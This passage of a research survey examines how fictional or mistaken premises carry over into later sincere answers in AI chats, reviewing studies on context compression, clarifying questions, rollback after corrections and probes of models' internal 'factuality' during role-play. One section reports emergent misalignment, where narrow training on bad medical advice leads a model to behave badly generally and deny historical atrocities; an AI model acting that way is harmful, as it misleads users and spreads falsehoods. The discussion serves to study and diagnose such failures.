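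AC3 treats the user's messages as the truth, which protects the specification from the assistant's mistakes but not from a premise the user supplied. If she had opened with "Now that the EU has banned coffee", the specification would probably repeat her mistake with more authority. In the story version, the analyser is instructed to consolidate everything she has asked for, so the specification would probably include her request for a story about a ban next to her question about packing. The question doesn't contradict the request, and the analyser would have no instruction to drop the request.

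### Finding the turn that went wrong

Reset discards far more than the faulty part. When the researchers planted a false statement in the assistant's turns, Reset removed it in 97.6 percent of conversations. But Reset kept 5 of 66 passages that the assistant had written naturally in other conversations, and Rewrite kept none.

Further results from Li and colleagues suggest that more selective removal would help. Their method of blanking earlier replies produced a small average gain, which combined large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong outcome, blanking every reply turned 50.9 percent of failed conversations into successes and 14.7 percent of successful ones into failures. It helped on tasks that involve calling software functions and hurt on coding, and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall. Blanking a single reply was often enough to improve a bad result, but how recent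 the reply was did not predict whether blanking it would help. Li and colleagues found the harmful replies by blanking each one and scoring the outcome, which an assistant in a live chat cannot do.

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, built software called Loci that estimates where an error occurred from the conversation itself. In their example, a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records departures before 6 p.m. Some turns later, the assistant proposes a flight and the user rejects it. The rejection shows that the assistant misread something, but not which message it misread.

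Loci considers every flight the user might want and asks which of the recorded readings would have to be wrong if she wanted that one. Flights that require fewer misreadings normally get a higher probability. The software then scores each reading:

$$c_i = \sum_{x} b(x)\,\bigl[1-\tilde{\ell}_i(x)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is a possible flight and $b(x)$ is the probability that the user wants it. The term $\tilde{\ell}_i(x)$ is 1 if that flight fits the assistant's reading of turn $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. The score $c_i$ is therefore the probability that reading $i$ rules out the flight the user wants. If the highest score is low, the software keeps everything. If it is high, the software deletes the reading with that score, and if it is in between, the software asks the user to confirm that reading.

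The test used games of twenty questions, with Llama 3.1 8B playing both sides and making its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, Loci needed an average of 8.1 more turns to reach the right answer, compared with 41.8 for restarting and 20.2 for checking the most recent readings first. Across the four subject areas, Loci needed 46 to 79 percent fewer turns than the best rival method. Recovery took considerably longer when the software relied on Llama's own ranking of its likely errors, just as AC3's analyser did worse when it read the assistant's reasoning.

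Restarting was less wasteful in dialogues about hotels and other bookings, where it took 3.17 turns, compared with 2.63 for Loci. Those users could restate a requirement in one answer, so losing it did little harm.

Loci suits a model's wrong guess, for instance about why a Paris shop cancelled a coffee order, provided that someone can list the possible causes. It doesn't suit the story, because the assistant understood the request and there is no misreading to locate. The user may also never reject the bad packing advice, since she has no reason to doubt it. Morosini and colleagues also assume that the user doesn't change her mind about what she wants.

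### Losing the turn that matters

People change their minds, and a shortened history can lose the message in which they did. *TPBench* (Park, Yoon and Lim, 2026) tests this on written dialogues about services such as hotels and trains. A user might ask for a hotel in the east and later add a price limit of 50 dollars. A compression method can keep the hotel request and drop the limit, leaving a history that looks sensible but is out of date.

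In their test, a model answers three kinds of question after compression: what the user first wanted, what the user wants now, and both together. Different methods did best on the first two. Keeping the earliest turns preserved the original goal almost as well as the full history on one of the two datasets, with accuracy of 0.480 versus 0.487. On two other collections of dialogues, keeping the latest turns preserved current values best. When about 30 percent of the dialogue was kept, every method did worse than the full history on the combined question.

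To check that the update mattered, Park and colleagues deleted only the turn that contained it. For comparison, they deleted an irrelevant turn of similar length and position by the same speaker. Accuracy on current values fell sharply without the update, even though some of the dialogues state the new value again, for example when the assistant confirms it. Deleting the irrelevant turn made no difference.

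A turn that cancels a premise is an update of this kind. Suppose the coffee user had believed in the ban and then written, "Oh, I see, that article was a joke." A compressed history that kept her original claim but dropped this message would be worse than either the full transcript or an empty one, because the model would see a sincere claim without its withdrawal. Compression could also drop a remark such as "that's enough of the story." Software that removes text to prevent carryover therefore has to cut withdrawals last.

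### Dropping the ban and bringing it back

In the coffee conversation, the user asks about packing and then wants another paragraph of the story. The rules would leave the model with the following:

| Rule | At the packing question | At the request for another paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Omit the model's replies | The ban remains in her request; the remark about the beans remains | The text of the story is missing |
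| Keep the last exchange | The minister's quote remains; the beans are missing | Only the packing exchange remains |
| Summarize the replies | The ban remains in her request and probably in the summaries; the beans remain | The story is reduced to a few sentences |
| Delete everything | The ban and the beans are both missing | The story is missing |
| AC3's Reset, if it acts | The ban probably remains in the specification; the beans may remain | Most of the story is missing |
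| The turn-by-turn filter | The ban remains in her request; the beans remain | The whole story returns if the filter chooses the full history |

Opening a temporary chat for the packing question has the same effect as deleting everything, except that the story survives in the original window.

A rule that gave her both answers would store the whole transcript and build a separate context for each message. For the packing question, it would leave out the request for the story and every reply the model wrote with that request in its context, but keep what she had said about her own trip. For the next paragraph of the story, it would load the story and leave out the packing exchange. This second omission is easy to forget, but without it the model might carry over its explanation that coffee is legal and have the fictional cafés serve espresso again.

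None of the systems described here does this. The turn-by-turn filter can restore the model's replies, but it never hides the user's premise. Its training rewarded preferred replies that used few resources, regardless of which statements were fictional. The researchers who built it also suggest storing short summaries of past turns and loading the full text only when a follow-up needs it, but they did not test this.

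*ACR* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is similar in one respect, because its software keeps the full history aside while the answering model reads an edited version. A controller picks one of six kinds of edit, or none, before each answer. But several of the edits would handle the coffee story badly. One keeps the passages closest in meaning to the current question, so it would probably keep a story about confiscated coffee when the user asks about packing coffee. Another finds false statements and corrects them in place, which would rewrite the ban inside the story. A third copies important earlier instructions to the end of the context as a reminder. Shen and colleagues tested the software on question-answering datasets, where a false statement in the history is simply an error.

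The categories in these studies don't provide a way to decide which frame a message belongs to. "Write a poem about the ban" could be mistaken for a new request, but the user wants the premise kept. "Wait, is any of that true?" is both a follow-up and a sincere question. The model can't answer it properly with the story hidden, because "that" would have nothing to refer to.

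## Clarifying questions and rebuilding after a correction

When a user's meaning is unclear, an assistant can ask, but chat models more often guess, and the guess becomes a premise for the rest of the conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that this does harm. The researchers gave 15 models 600 instructions, for tasks such as writing a function or solving a word problem, either whole or one piece per message. Scores were 39 percent lower on average when the instructions arrived in pieces. When the researchers listed the same pieces in one message, the models kept 95 percent of their original score, so rewording the instructions caused little of the drop.

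Laban and colleagues attributed the drop partly to premature answers. The models proposed full solutions before they had all the requirements, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on those early attempts. A last message that restated all the requirements raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6 percent, well below the 93.0 percent it reached when given the whole instruction at once.

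Later researchers disagreed about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found the same collapse in a newer model, GPT-5.2, which fell from above 90 percent to 48.5. They consider an early guess a sensible result of training that rewards helpful answers and discourages evasive ones. They think the collapse occurs because users write in fragments and the model reads them as an average user would have meant them. They added a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the answering model. With the mediator, GPT-5.2 recovered to 72.6 percent. GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6 percent on its own, 73.9 with the mediator, 54.7 with an ordinary summary and 56.5 with a memory system called Mem0.

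In these experiments, the user adds details but rarely says that the model guessed wrong. *Clarification Is Not Correction*, published by Meta researchers in September 2026, is about what happens after the user does say so.

### Traces of a corrected guess

In an example from the Meta researchers, a user wants help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant takes this to mean a board meeting and writes something smooth and strategic. The user explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a rollout failed. The assistant adds the root causes, but the new draft still presents the failure as a learning moment and is vague about the operational details.

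They call this old-hypothesis contamination, meaning traces in a final answer of an interpretation that a later turn has ruled out. The traces may lie in the wording, the meaning or the structure. The premise here is the model's own guess about what the user wants. Formally, contamination is the degree to which an answer fits the ruled-out interpretation better than the correct one:

$$C(y; z^-, z^+) = \max\bigl(0,\ \phi(y, z^-) - \phi(y, z^+)\bigr)$$

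Here $y$ is the answer, $z^-$ the interpretation the user has ruled out, $z^+$ the one she has confirmed, and $\phi$ a measure of how strongly the answer supports an interpretation. Instead of using this formula, the experiments had Gemini 2.5 Pro read each answer and rate its contamination. The ratings can exceed 1, so an average of 0.177 does not mean that 17.7 percent of answers were contaminated.

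The main set held 290 short dialogues about writing, planning and coding. Each opened with an ambiguous request, and a later turn clarified what the user meant. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of which was also the judge.

They first gave the models equivalent information in different orders, and recorded how often the answer did what the user wanted.

| Version of the task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, success | Gemini 2.5 Flash, success |
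|---|---|---|
| Full request | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarified request first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Pro met the explicit constraints about 74 percent of the time in all three versions. It seems to have included what the user asked for but gotten the answer as a whole wrong more often, like the memo that lists the root causes but reads like a board paper. The researchers treat the order effect only as an early sign. Models are sensitive to order for other reasons, and contamination did not follow the same pattern in every model.

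Coding had the worst results in the ambiguous-first dialogues. Its success rate was 24.4 percent, compared with 69.3 percent in writing, and its contamination was 0.256, compared with 0.125. A wrong guess about a program determines its interfaces and data structures, which the rest of the code depends on, whereas a model can fix a wrong guess about a memo's audience by rewriting sentences one by one. In coding, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5 percent of cases but changed their behavior in 86.4 percent. A reply to the Paris question that begins "Right, leaving the story aside" is therefore weak evidence that the model has left it aside.

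### Summaries, ledgers and lists of hypotheses

The researchers then compared several common ways of keeping track of a conversation.

| Method | Success | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 43.2% | 0.177 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 44.3% | 0.182 |
| Summary of the conversation | 48.7% | 0.228 |
| Single-state ledger | 44.6% | 0.295 |

A single-state ledger explicitly records the current task. It holds only one interpretation, so the model has to choose one before the user has said enough. The summary produced the most successful answers but also more contaminated answers than the full conversation did, so a remedy can increase both success and contamination.

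The researchers found that 62.5 percent of the summaries had turned an open question into a settled one, while only 5 percent had adopted the wrong interpretation. The summaries therefore mostly failed by dropping uncertainty. For example, a summarizer reads that the memo may be for the board and writes that it is. The saved note "user is worried about the EU coffee ban" has a similar flaw, because it keeps the ban but leaves out that it came from a story.

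Having the models list multiple hypotheses did not help by itself. Average contamination rose to 1.029, the worst of any method. As the list grew from one hypothesis to five, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rose from 4.7 to 19.1 percent, while Flash's fell from 22.6 to 5.0 percent. The researchers think a list is useful only if something also removes the hypotheses that the user has ruled out. Software that maintains premise records is meant to do this outside the model.

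### Starting again from the corrected request

The rollback experiment tested that idea. In the ordinary condition, the user clarified and the model answered. The rollback condition added an instruction to discard prior assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified requirement. With that instruction, contamination fell from 0.100 to 0.000, and success rose from 17.5 to 27.5 percent.

The improvement is encouraging but rests on few cases. The intervention experiments had 200 trials in total, and the two success rates would fit 7 and 11 successes out of 40, a difference that chance could easily produce. A contamination score of zero is also less impressive than it sounds. In a separate analysis, the judge found no contaminated final answers from step-by-step reasoning, although that method's contamination score averaged 0.182 in the main comparison.

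Another small experiment compared four policies for answering an ambiguous request.

| Policy | What the model does | Committed to a wrong reading | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Answers at once | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions | States its assumptions, then answers | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | Asks a question before answering | 0.0% | 0.40 |
| Two-phase | Settles the open points, then writes a new answer from the clarified request | 0.0% | 0.00 |

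Asking a clarifying question prevented every wrong commitment, but some contamination remained unless the model also rebuilt its answer. These figures would be consistent with about ten answers per policy, so the ranking is more believable than the exact values. Ratings are also hard to compare across experiments, since direct answers scored 1.20 here and answers after an ordinary clarification scored 0.100 in the rollback test.

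The researchers outline a fuller version of the two-phase procedure. Suppose a user asks for an email to the Paris shop that cancelled her coffee order.

1. The assistant lists the plausible readings. She may want a refund, a new delivery or an apology.
2. It looks for open points that would change the answer substantially. The purpose of the email would change nearly every sentence, whereas the choice between "Dear" and "Hello" would not.
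3. Since an important point is open, it asks whether she wants her money back or still wants the coffee.
4. She replies that she still wants it, that it is for a wedding on Saturday, and that the card she paid with had expired. The assistant strikes out the refund and the apology, and adds the reading that she needs an urgent delivery paid for with a new card.
5. It writes the email from the surviving reading, without editing any earlier draft.

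The rule for step 3 is:

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{ask about } S & \text{if } S \neq \varnothing \\ \text{answer according to } z^* & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$S$ is the set of open points whose effect on the answer exceeds some threshold, and $z^*$ is the most probable reading. Step 5 matters most if the assistant has already written a complaint. If the assistant only edited that complaint, it would probably add the new card details but keep the stern opening, and the shop would receive an angry letter about the customer's own expired card.

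The experiment used only prompts that approximate this procedure. It tested neither software that stores the readings nor a way to set the threshold, which determines how often a user has to answer questions.

### Why the rollback worked when verbal resets had failed

The rollback instruction is a verbal reset, since the wrong guess stays in the context. Shnaidman's ordinary reset brought only two of fourteen pairs back to the clean baseline, but that experiment differs from Meta's in enough ways to explain the apparent contradiction.

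In Shnaidman's conversations, the premise was a false claim that a user pressed three times, and the model had usually agreed with it. In Meta's, the premise was the model's guess about what a user wanted, which she then corrected. She is the authority on her own wishes, so the conversation gives no reason to keep the old guess. Her correction also gives the model something definite to write, such as a memo for a postmortem, whereas a model that has to forget a claim about a law question has only its own uncertain knowledge of law. In this respect, rollback resembles Shnaidman's trusted-evidence condition, which also left the history in place and gave the model something better to use.

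Gemini 2.5 Pro is also much stronger than the small open-weight models Shnaidman tested. No model was tested in both experiments, so it isn't clear how much this difference contributes.

Shnaidman's measurement was also far more sensitive because it detected small shifts in the probability of the wrong option. The Meta judge looked for visible traces in finished text, and a leftover tendency of 5 percent would leave no trace in most answers. The rollback comparison also lacked a clean baseline, so we can't tell from its 27.5 percent success rate whether the models had recovered fully. Rollback would probably look much less complete under Shnaidman's test, and the ordinary reset would look better under Meta's.

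Neither experiment shows what rollback does to a hypothetical that the user wants to keep. In Meta's tasks, nobody wants the ruled-out interpretation back. If the coffee user corrected a detail of her story and the software then prompted the model to discard its prior assumptions, the model might discard the ban too.

### What a question costs the user

In a further test, *Clarification Is Not Correction* compared direct answers with a policy of asking whenever something was uncertain. Without the policy, the models asked in 15 percent of cases and committed to a wrong reading in 42.5 percent. With it, they asked every time and never committed to a wrong reading. But every request in the test was ambiguous by design, so a model that always asked was almost certain to do well. Users of real assistants also send many clear requests, and asking about those wastes their time.

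Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, built a benchmark called RegretBench that charges for questions. Each item is a request with several possible meanings, one of which a simulated user has in mind. The model may ask up to five questions before it answers, and receives a reward:

$$R = U - C - P$$

$U$ is 1 if the model ends up with the user's intended meaning and 0 otherwise. $C$ is a penalty that grows with the amount of text the assistant writes, and $P$ adds penalties for problems such as irrelevant or redundant questions. The table gives results for questions about people, places and facts, with a cooperative user.

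| Model | Found the right meaning | Average questioning turns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.659 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.658 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.439 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.00 | 0.274 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.236 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout answered correctly equally often, but Scout needed almost twice as many turns and earned a third less. K2-V2 almost never asked clarifying questions and usually answered incorrectly.

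Ta and colleagues also measured regret, the reward a model loses compared with a reference planner that works from the possible meanings and the questions that separate them. On their normalized scale, a score of 0 matches the planner and 1 matches the best answer without any questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest regret, at 0.56, so even the best model gained less than half of the reward that asking questions could have added.

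Asking clarifying questions was less worthwhile when users were less cooperative. When the simulated user gave contradictory replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash took 2.33 turns instead of 1.07 and still found the right meaning slightly less often. The cost term only roughly approximates a person's patience, because it measures how much the assistant writes, not how annoying the question is. K2-Think V2's reward is very low mostly because its text is long.

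### Asking the right question and using the reply

A model can ask for clarification when it should and still give a wrong answer. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on conversations about company accounts. Before training, the models almost always answered ambiguous questions directly. Afterwards, Llama asked for clarification on 68 percent of them and Qwen on 71 percent, with almost no increase in questions about clear requests. But when they did ask, Llama's final answer was correct only 28 percent of the time and Qwen's only 18 percent.

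Su and Healey conclude that using the user's reply is the main bottleneck, but their figure doesn't isolate that step. It covers every case in which the model asked something, including cases where it asked about the wrong thing and the simulated user replied only that the question was irrelevant. Some of the failures therefore came from bad questions. The answers also required reading and calculating from financial tables, which is hard for models of this size even when the user's question is clear.

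Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models to ask at the right time and to ask usefully, with a separate reward for each. Their method, CIGAsk, scores a question by how much the user's reply helps:

$$IG = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{history with the reply}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{history without it})$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to it. The reply to a vague question such as "Could you provide more context?" barely changes this probability, while the reply to "Which period are you asking about?" gives the year needed to answer. The copy has to stay fixed because when the researchers let the model in training score its own questions, it asked clarifying questions for only 23 percent of ambiguous requests.

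The timing reward adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous request and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. A direct answer to a clear request adds nothing, presumably because most requests are clear and a model could otherwise increase its reward by never asking.

On the same company-accounts data, the 7-billion-parameter version asked about 87 percent of ambiguous requests and 26 percent of clear ones. Prompting alone did much worse. One prompt made the model ask about everything, and its answers were worse than when it asked nothing. Another let the model choose, and it asked about 33 percent of the ambiguous requests and 41 percent of the clear ones. When the model answered after asking, its answers scored 0.768 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Su and Healey used a stricter measure, so the figures aren't directly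 comparable, but the result suggests that better questions remove part of the bottleneck in their study.

The 26 percent is a bigger problem than it looks because only about 16 percent of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test questions have the same mix, roughly three in five of the model's questions went to users who had already been clear. On ordinary trivia questions, which the model had not seen in training, it asked only 6 to 9 percent of the time. All the users were simulated and cooperative, and the main results come from a single training run.

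The best evidence from real people concerns images. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewarded a model for recovering them by asking a simulated user. Allowed one question per hidden detail, the model recovered 78.2 percent of them after training, compared with 27.7 percent before. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14 percent both before and after, so training had improved its questions rather than its guesses.

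Then 76 people tried to recreate photographs with the trained and untrained assistants, in 456 sessions. They got closer matches with the trained one, while answering fewer questions and spending less time. The participants decided when to stop, and the assistant always had another question ready, so this result shows that the trained assistant asked better questions, but not that it knew when to stop asking. In simulation, M R and colleagues let the trained models decide when to stop. The models stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details than when they had to ask one question per detail.

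### "In the story or in reality?"

The same researchers give a general formula for the value of a question:

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Bigl[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Bigr] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ the question, $o$ the user's reply, $y$ the assistant's answer and $U$ how useful that answer is to the user. The value of a question is the expected usefulness of the best answer after hearing the reply, minus the expected usefulness of the best answer now. A question is worth asking when its value exceeds the trouble it causes.

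In the coffee conversation, the clarifying question would be whether the user means the story or the real world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replying to it gives her 1 unit of trouble. If she means the story, a real-world answer gives her 2 units, because she reads a useless reply and has to write again. If she means the real world, a story answer gives her 20, because she leaves her coffee at home. Let $q$ be the probability that she means the real world. Her reply would settle the matter, so the value of asking is the expected trouble from the better guess, which is the smaller of $20q$ and $2(1-q)$.

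| Message | $q$ | Expected cost of a real-world answer | Expected cost of a story answer | Value of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I fly to Paris tomorrow, may I pack coffee?" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18 | 0.2 | Answer about the real world |
| "What happens to a traveller with coffee in her bag?" | 0.3 | 1.4 | 6 | 1.4 | Ask |
| "What does the minister say to her?" | 0.02 | 1.96 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Answer within the story |

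With these values, asking is the best choice only when $q$ lies between 0.05 and 0.5, meaning the message probably belongs to the story but could well be sincere. Higher stakes don't make a question about the Paris message more worthwhile. If a wrong story answer carried a loss of 1,000, as it might with a drug interaction, the real-world answer would still have an expected loss of only 0.2. Higher stakes do matter for messages that look like fiction, because asking would then be the best choice even at a $q$ of 0.02.

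The calculation assumes that the model uses the reply properly. If it did so only 70 percent of the time and otherwise used its best guess, the value of asking in the middle row would drop from 1.4 to 0.98, and the question would no longer be worthwhile.

A short answer can often cover both readings, for example "In the story, customs takes it. In reality, you may bring coffee to Paris." If the extra sentence carries a penalty of 0.3 for the reader, then in the middle row, covering both readings is better than asking. This doesn't suit long pieces of work, since nobody wants two versions of a chapter, and it would spoil the minister's quote.

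The weak point is $q$, because the model has to estimate it from the same context that causes carryover. If several pages about confiscated suitcases led the model to set $q$ at 0.02 for the Paris message, it would answer within the story without asking. Asking helps when the model is uncertain, and in the Meta test the models seldom asked unless told to, even though a question would have helped every time.

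None of these studies tested a clarifying question about whether the user means the story or the real world. The ambiguities in RegretBench are about which person, product or condition the user means, and those in the company accounts are often about which year. A proper test would start with a story and follow it with messages that are sincere, fictional or ambiguous. It would score the final answer as well as the decision to ask, because the story stays in the context after the user replies "in reality". The ask-first policy in Meta's experiment also left traces of the old guess. The test should then ask for another paragraph of the story, to check that the ban still holds after the answer about reality.

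## Labelling a premise as fiction or supposition

A label marks a premise as fiction or supposition when it enters the conversation, whereas a clarifying question establishes its purpose afterward. The user can write "this is fiction" above her request for the coffee story, or the chat software can wrap the story in a marker that the model reads with it. The story stays in the context, so she can return to it, and the model doesn't interrupt her with a question. The label helps only if the model takes it into account when she asks about her luggage.

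No published experiment appears to test this directly by putting the same false premise into a conversation with and without a label such as "fiction" or "hypothetical" and then asking a sincere question. The closest results concern claims rather than stories. In Shnaidman's controls, mentioning a wrong option in passing had less effect when the sentence called the option unsupported or incorrect. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) took 167 conversations in which a model had just accepted a user's false answer and rewrote the history to present the false claims as either assertions or explicitly unverified quotations. The quotations reduced Llama's false answers but, as the researchers point out, they also added a warning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label.

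Wording can matter even without a label. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a test that presented 25 falsehoods to a small model, Minerva-7B, in five wordings, always ending with the same question. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted, the model got 16 facts wrong that it got right under another wording, while the reverse happened once.

### Reading "factuality" from a model's activations

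The main evidence on fiction comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports measurements inside Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google.

1. They collected yes/no questions with settled answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. "Yes" was correct as often as "no".
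2. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". As a model reads a word, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the answer.
3. They fitted a simple classifier, which gives each number a weight and adds up the results, so that correct answers score high and incorrect ones low. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far an answer lies along it.
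4. They scored the answers to other questions, first with an empty context and then after a conversation.

They summarized the scores as a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{i} \bigl[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\bigr]$$

Here $q_i$ is a question, $a_i^+$ its correct answer, $a_i^-$ its incorrect answer, and $\phi$ the classifier's score. The margin is positive when the correct answers score higher overall and negative when the incorrect answers do.

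The first version of this direction failed an easy test. In a short exchange that the researchers put in the context, the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. After two examples, incorrect answers scored higher than correct ones. The classifier had apparently learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the true one. The researchers refitted it with opposite-day examples included, so that the direction would track the truth whether or not the model was supposed to state it.

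### Playing a part and telling a story

The improved direction was tested on two conversations replayed to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Margins hardly moved on general science questions but turned negative on questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The same thing happened when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. When a script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the margin shifted back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

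Gemma's accuracy also fell on the same topics. The shift in activations does not by itself show that the model answers wrongly, because the researchers supplied both answers and measured how the model processed them. They acknowledge that they could not verify whether this direction causes the model's answers.

| Questions about | Empty context | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
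|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not given |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not given | not given | 0 |

The opposite-day column mostly shows obedience, since nobody had ended the game. The chakras result shows carryover more clearly, but nothing in the questions indicated that the role-play was over, so a model that stayed in character would also score zero. The consciousness questions are harder to interpret because their "correct" answers include claims about the model's own experience that philosophers dispute.

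The researchers then replaced the conversations with science-fiction stories, which another model had written in reply to a user's request. The margin barely changed after a story about a civilization inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious, but much less than after the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models adapt more when a conversation implies that they have played a role than when the pretence is explicit.

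This is the best evidence that the word "story" in the coffee user's request already protects her to some extent. The set-up is close to hers, with a request, a story and then a question. But there were only two stories, and the researchers report no accuracy for either, so the weak shift does not show how often the model would answer wrongly. Explicit pretence was also not the only difference between the stories and the conversations, which ran over several turns and had the model make claims in its own voice.

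Both stories were outlandish too. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that when a passage contradicts what a model has learned, the model relies on its own knowledge more often the less plausible the passage is. A legislature could actually ban coffee, which makes that premise more plausible than a civilization inside the sun, so the coffee story could have a stronger effect than either of the two that Lampinen and colleagues tried.

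Some independent evidence supports the idea that roles matter more than content. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far three open-weight models moved away from their usual assistant character. Bounded tasks, how-to questions and coding kept the models in character, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature pulled them out. The consciousness conversation is of the second type. A request for a funny news story looks more like a bounded task, though the study's list does not include fiction. A practical question may also help end a role, since *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that assigned characters fade faster in task-focused dialogues than in dialogues about the character.

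Lampinen and colleagues also tried ending the role explicitly. After the chakras conversation, the user tells the model that it has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its responses, and the scripted reply criticizes them. This moved the margin on the chakras questions well back towards the correct answers but did not make it positive. It also lowered the margin on general questions, although accuracy on them stayed at 94.8 percent. A label that comes after the role-play therefore seems to undo only part of the role-play's effect, much like the verbal resets in Shnaidman's experiment.

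### Characters with false beliefs

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much less change when a model played a part. They had models speak as 15 historical figures, such as Darwin. They wrote false statements that each figure would have believed, for instance that a luminiferous aether carries light waves. For comparison, they also wrote false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected.

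They used a classifier on the model's activations to measure whether it represented a statement as true. They fitted the classifier to plain true and false statements and scaled it so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also ran two behavioral tests. In the first, they presented the false belief as the model's own statement, then asked whether it was sure, adding that many experts disagree. In the second, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the belief.

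With only a system prompt describing the character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as that character every time. Its internal scores barely followed. The character's own false beliefs scored slightly higher than the falsehoods that the character would have rejected, but nowhere near the level of true statements. The researchers got a similar result from up to 32 biographical questions and answers placed in the context. Training the model changed more, depending on the kind of training:

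| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in the score of false beliefs | Stood by the belief when challenged | Reasoned from the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training writes a short description of a character's voice and worldview, then trains the model to answer accordingly and describe itself as that character. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The emergent misalignment row covers different falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

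The deeper the method used to instill a false belief, the more willing the model was to stand by it, and prompting is the shallowest method. This is reassuring for a user who sets up a character with a prompt and wants the role kept separate from the facts. But the model often withdrew the belief while still speaking as the character, which makes it less useful to a novelist who wants Darwin to keep believing in the aether when someone asks "Are you sure?" That question doesn't make clear whether the user has stepped out of the role-play, so the same retraction could be a proper sincere answer or an over-correction.

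The two studies seem to conflict, since Lampinen and colleagues found large reversals after role-play and Sturgeon and colleagues found almost none. One plausible reason is that telling the model to be a named character, such as Darwin, clearly labels its answers as pretence, whereas in the chakras conversation the model makes its strange claims as Gemma. The studies also used different models and questions, and Sturgeon and colleagues never tested a sincere question after the role had ended, because they kept the character's prompt in place throughout. Replaying the chakras conversation with a named guru in place of Gemma would help separate these explanations.

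If the explanation is right, the minister's quote in the coffee story is strongly labelled as fiction because it comes from a character. The rest of the news story is weakly labelled because it imitates factual reporting, and only the user's request shows that it is invented.

Other evidence suggests that a model can represent a premise as false and still act on it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in Qwen3-8B's system prompt, inside a tag called "facts". Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the unmodified model's activations at well above the normal level. When the model acted on such a fact, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. For the traveller, this would be a mild form of carryover, because an answer that begins "according to the story, customs officers will take your coffee" at least lets her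 see the mistake. But a label in the context does not guarantee that the model will mention it.

### What a character isn't supposed to know

Labels can also fail in the opposite direction, when a character's speech includes information the character shouldn't have. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, gives the example of a video-game character who speaks no Spanish. Within earshot, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror and its hiding place, a warehouse. A companion then wants to know what the conversation was about, and the character's reply includes both the mirror and the warehouse. The language model that writes the character's lines has read the Spanish sentence, along with a list of the languages the character speaks.

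Every premise here is fictional, and nobody asks a sincere question. But the task is similar in structure to the Paris question. In both, the model's context contains text marked as off limits, and the model should reply without using it.

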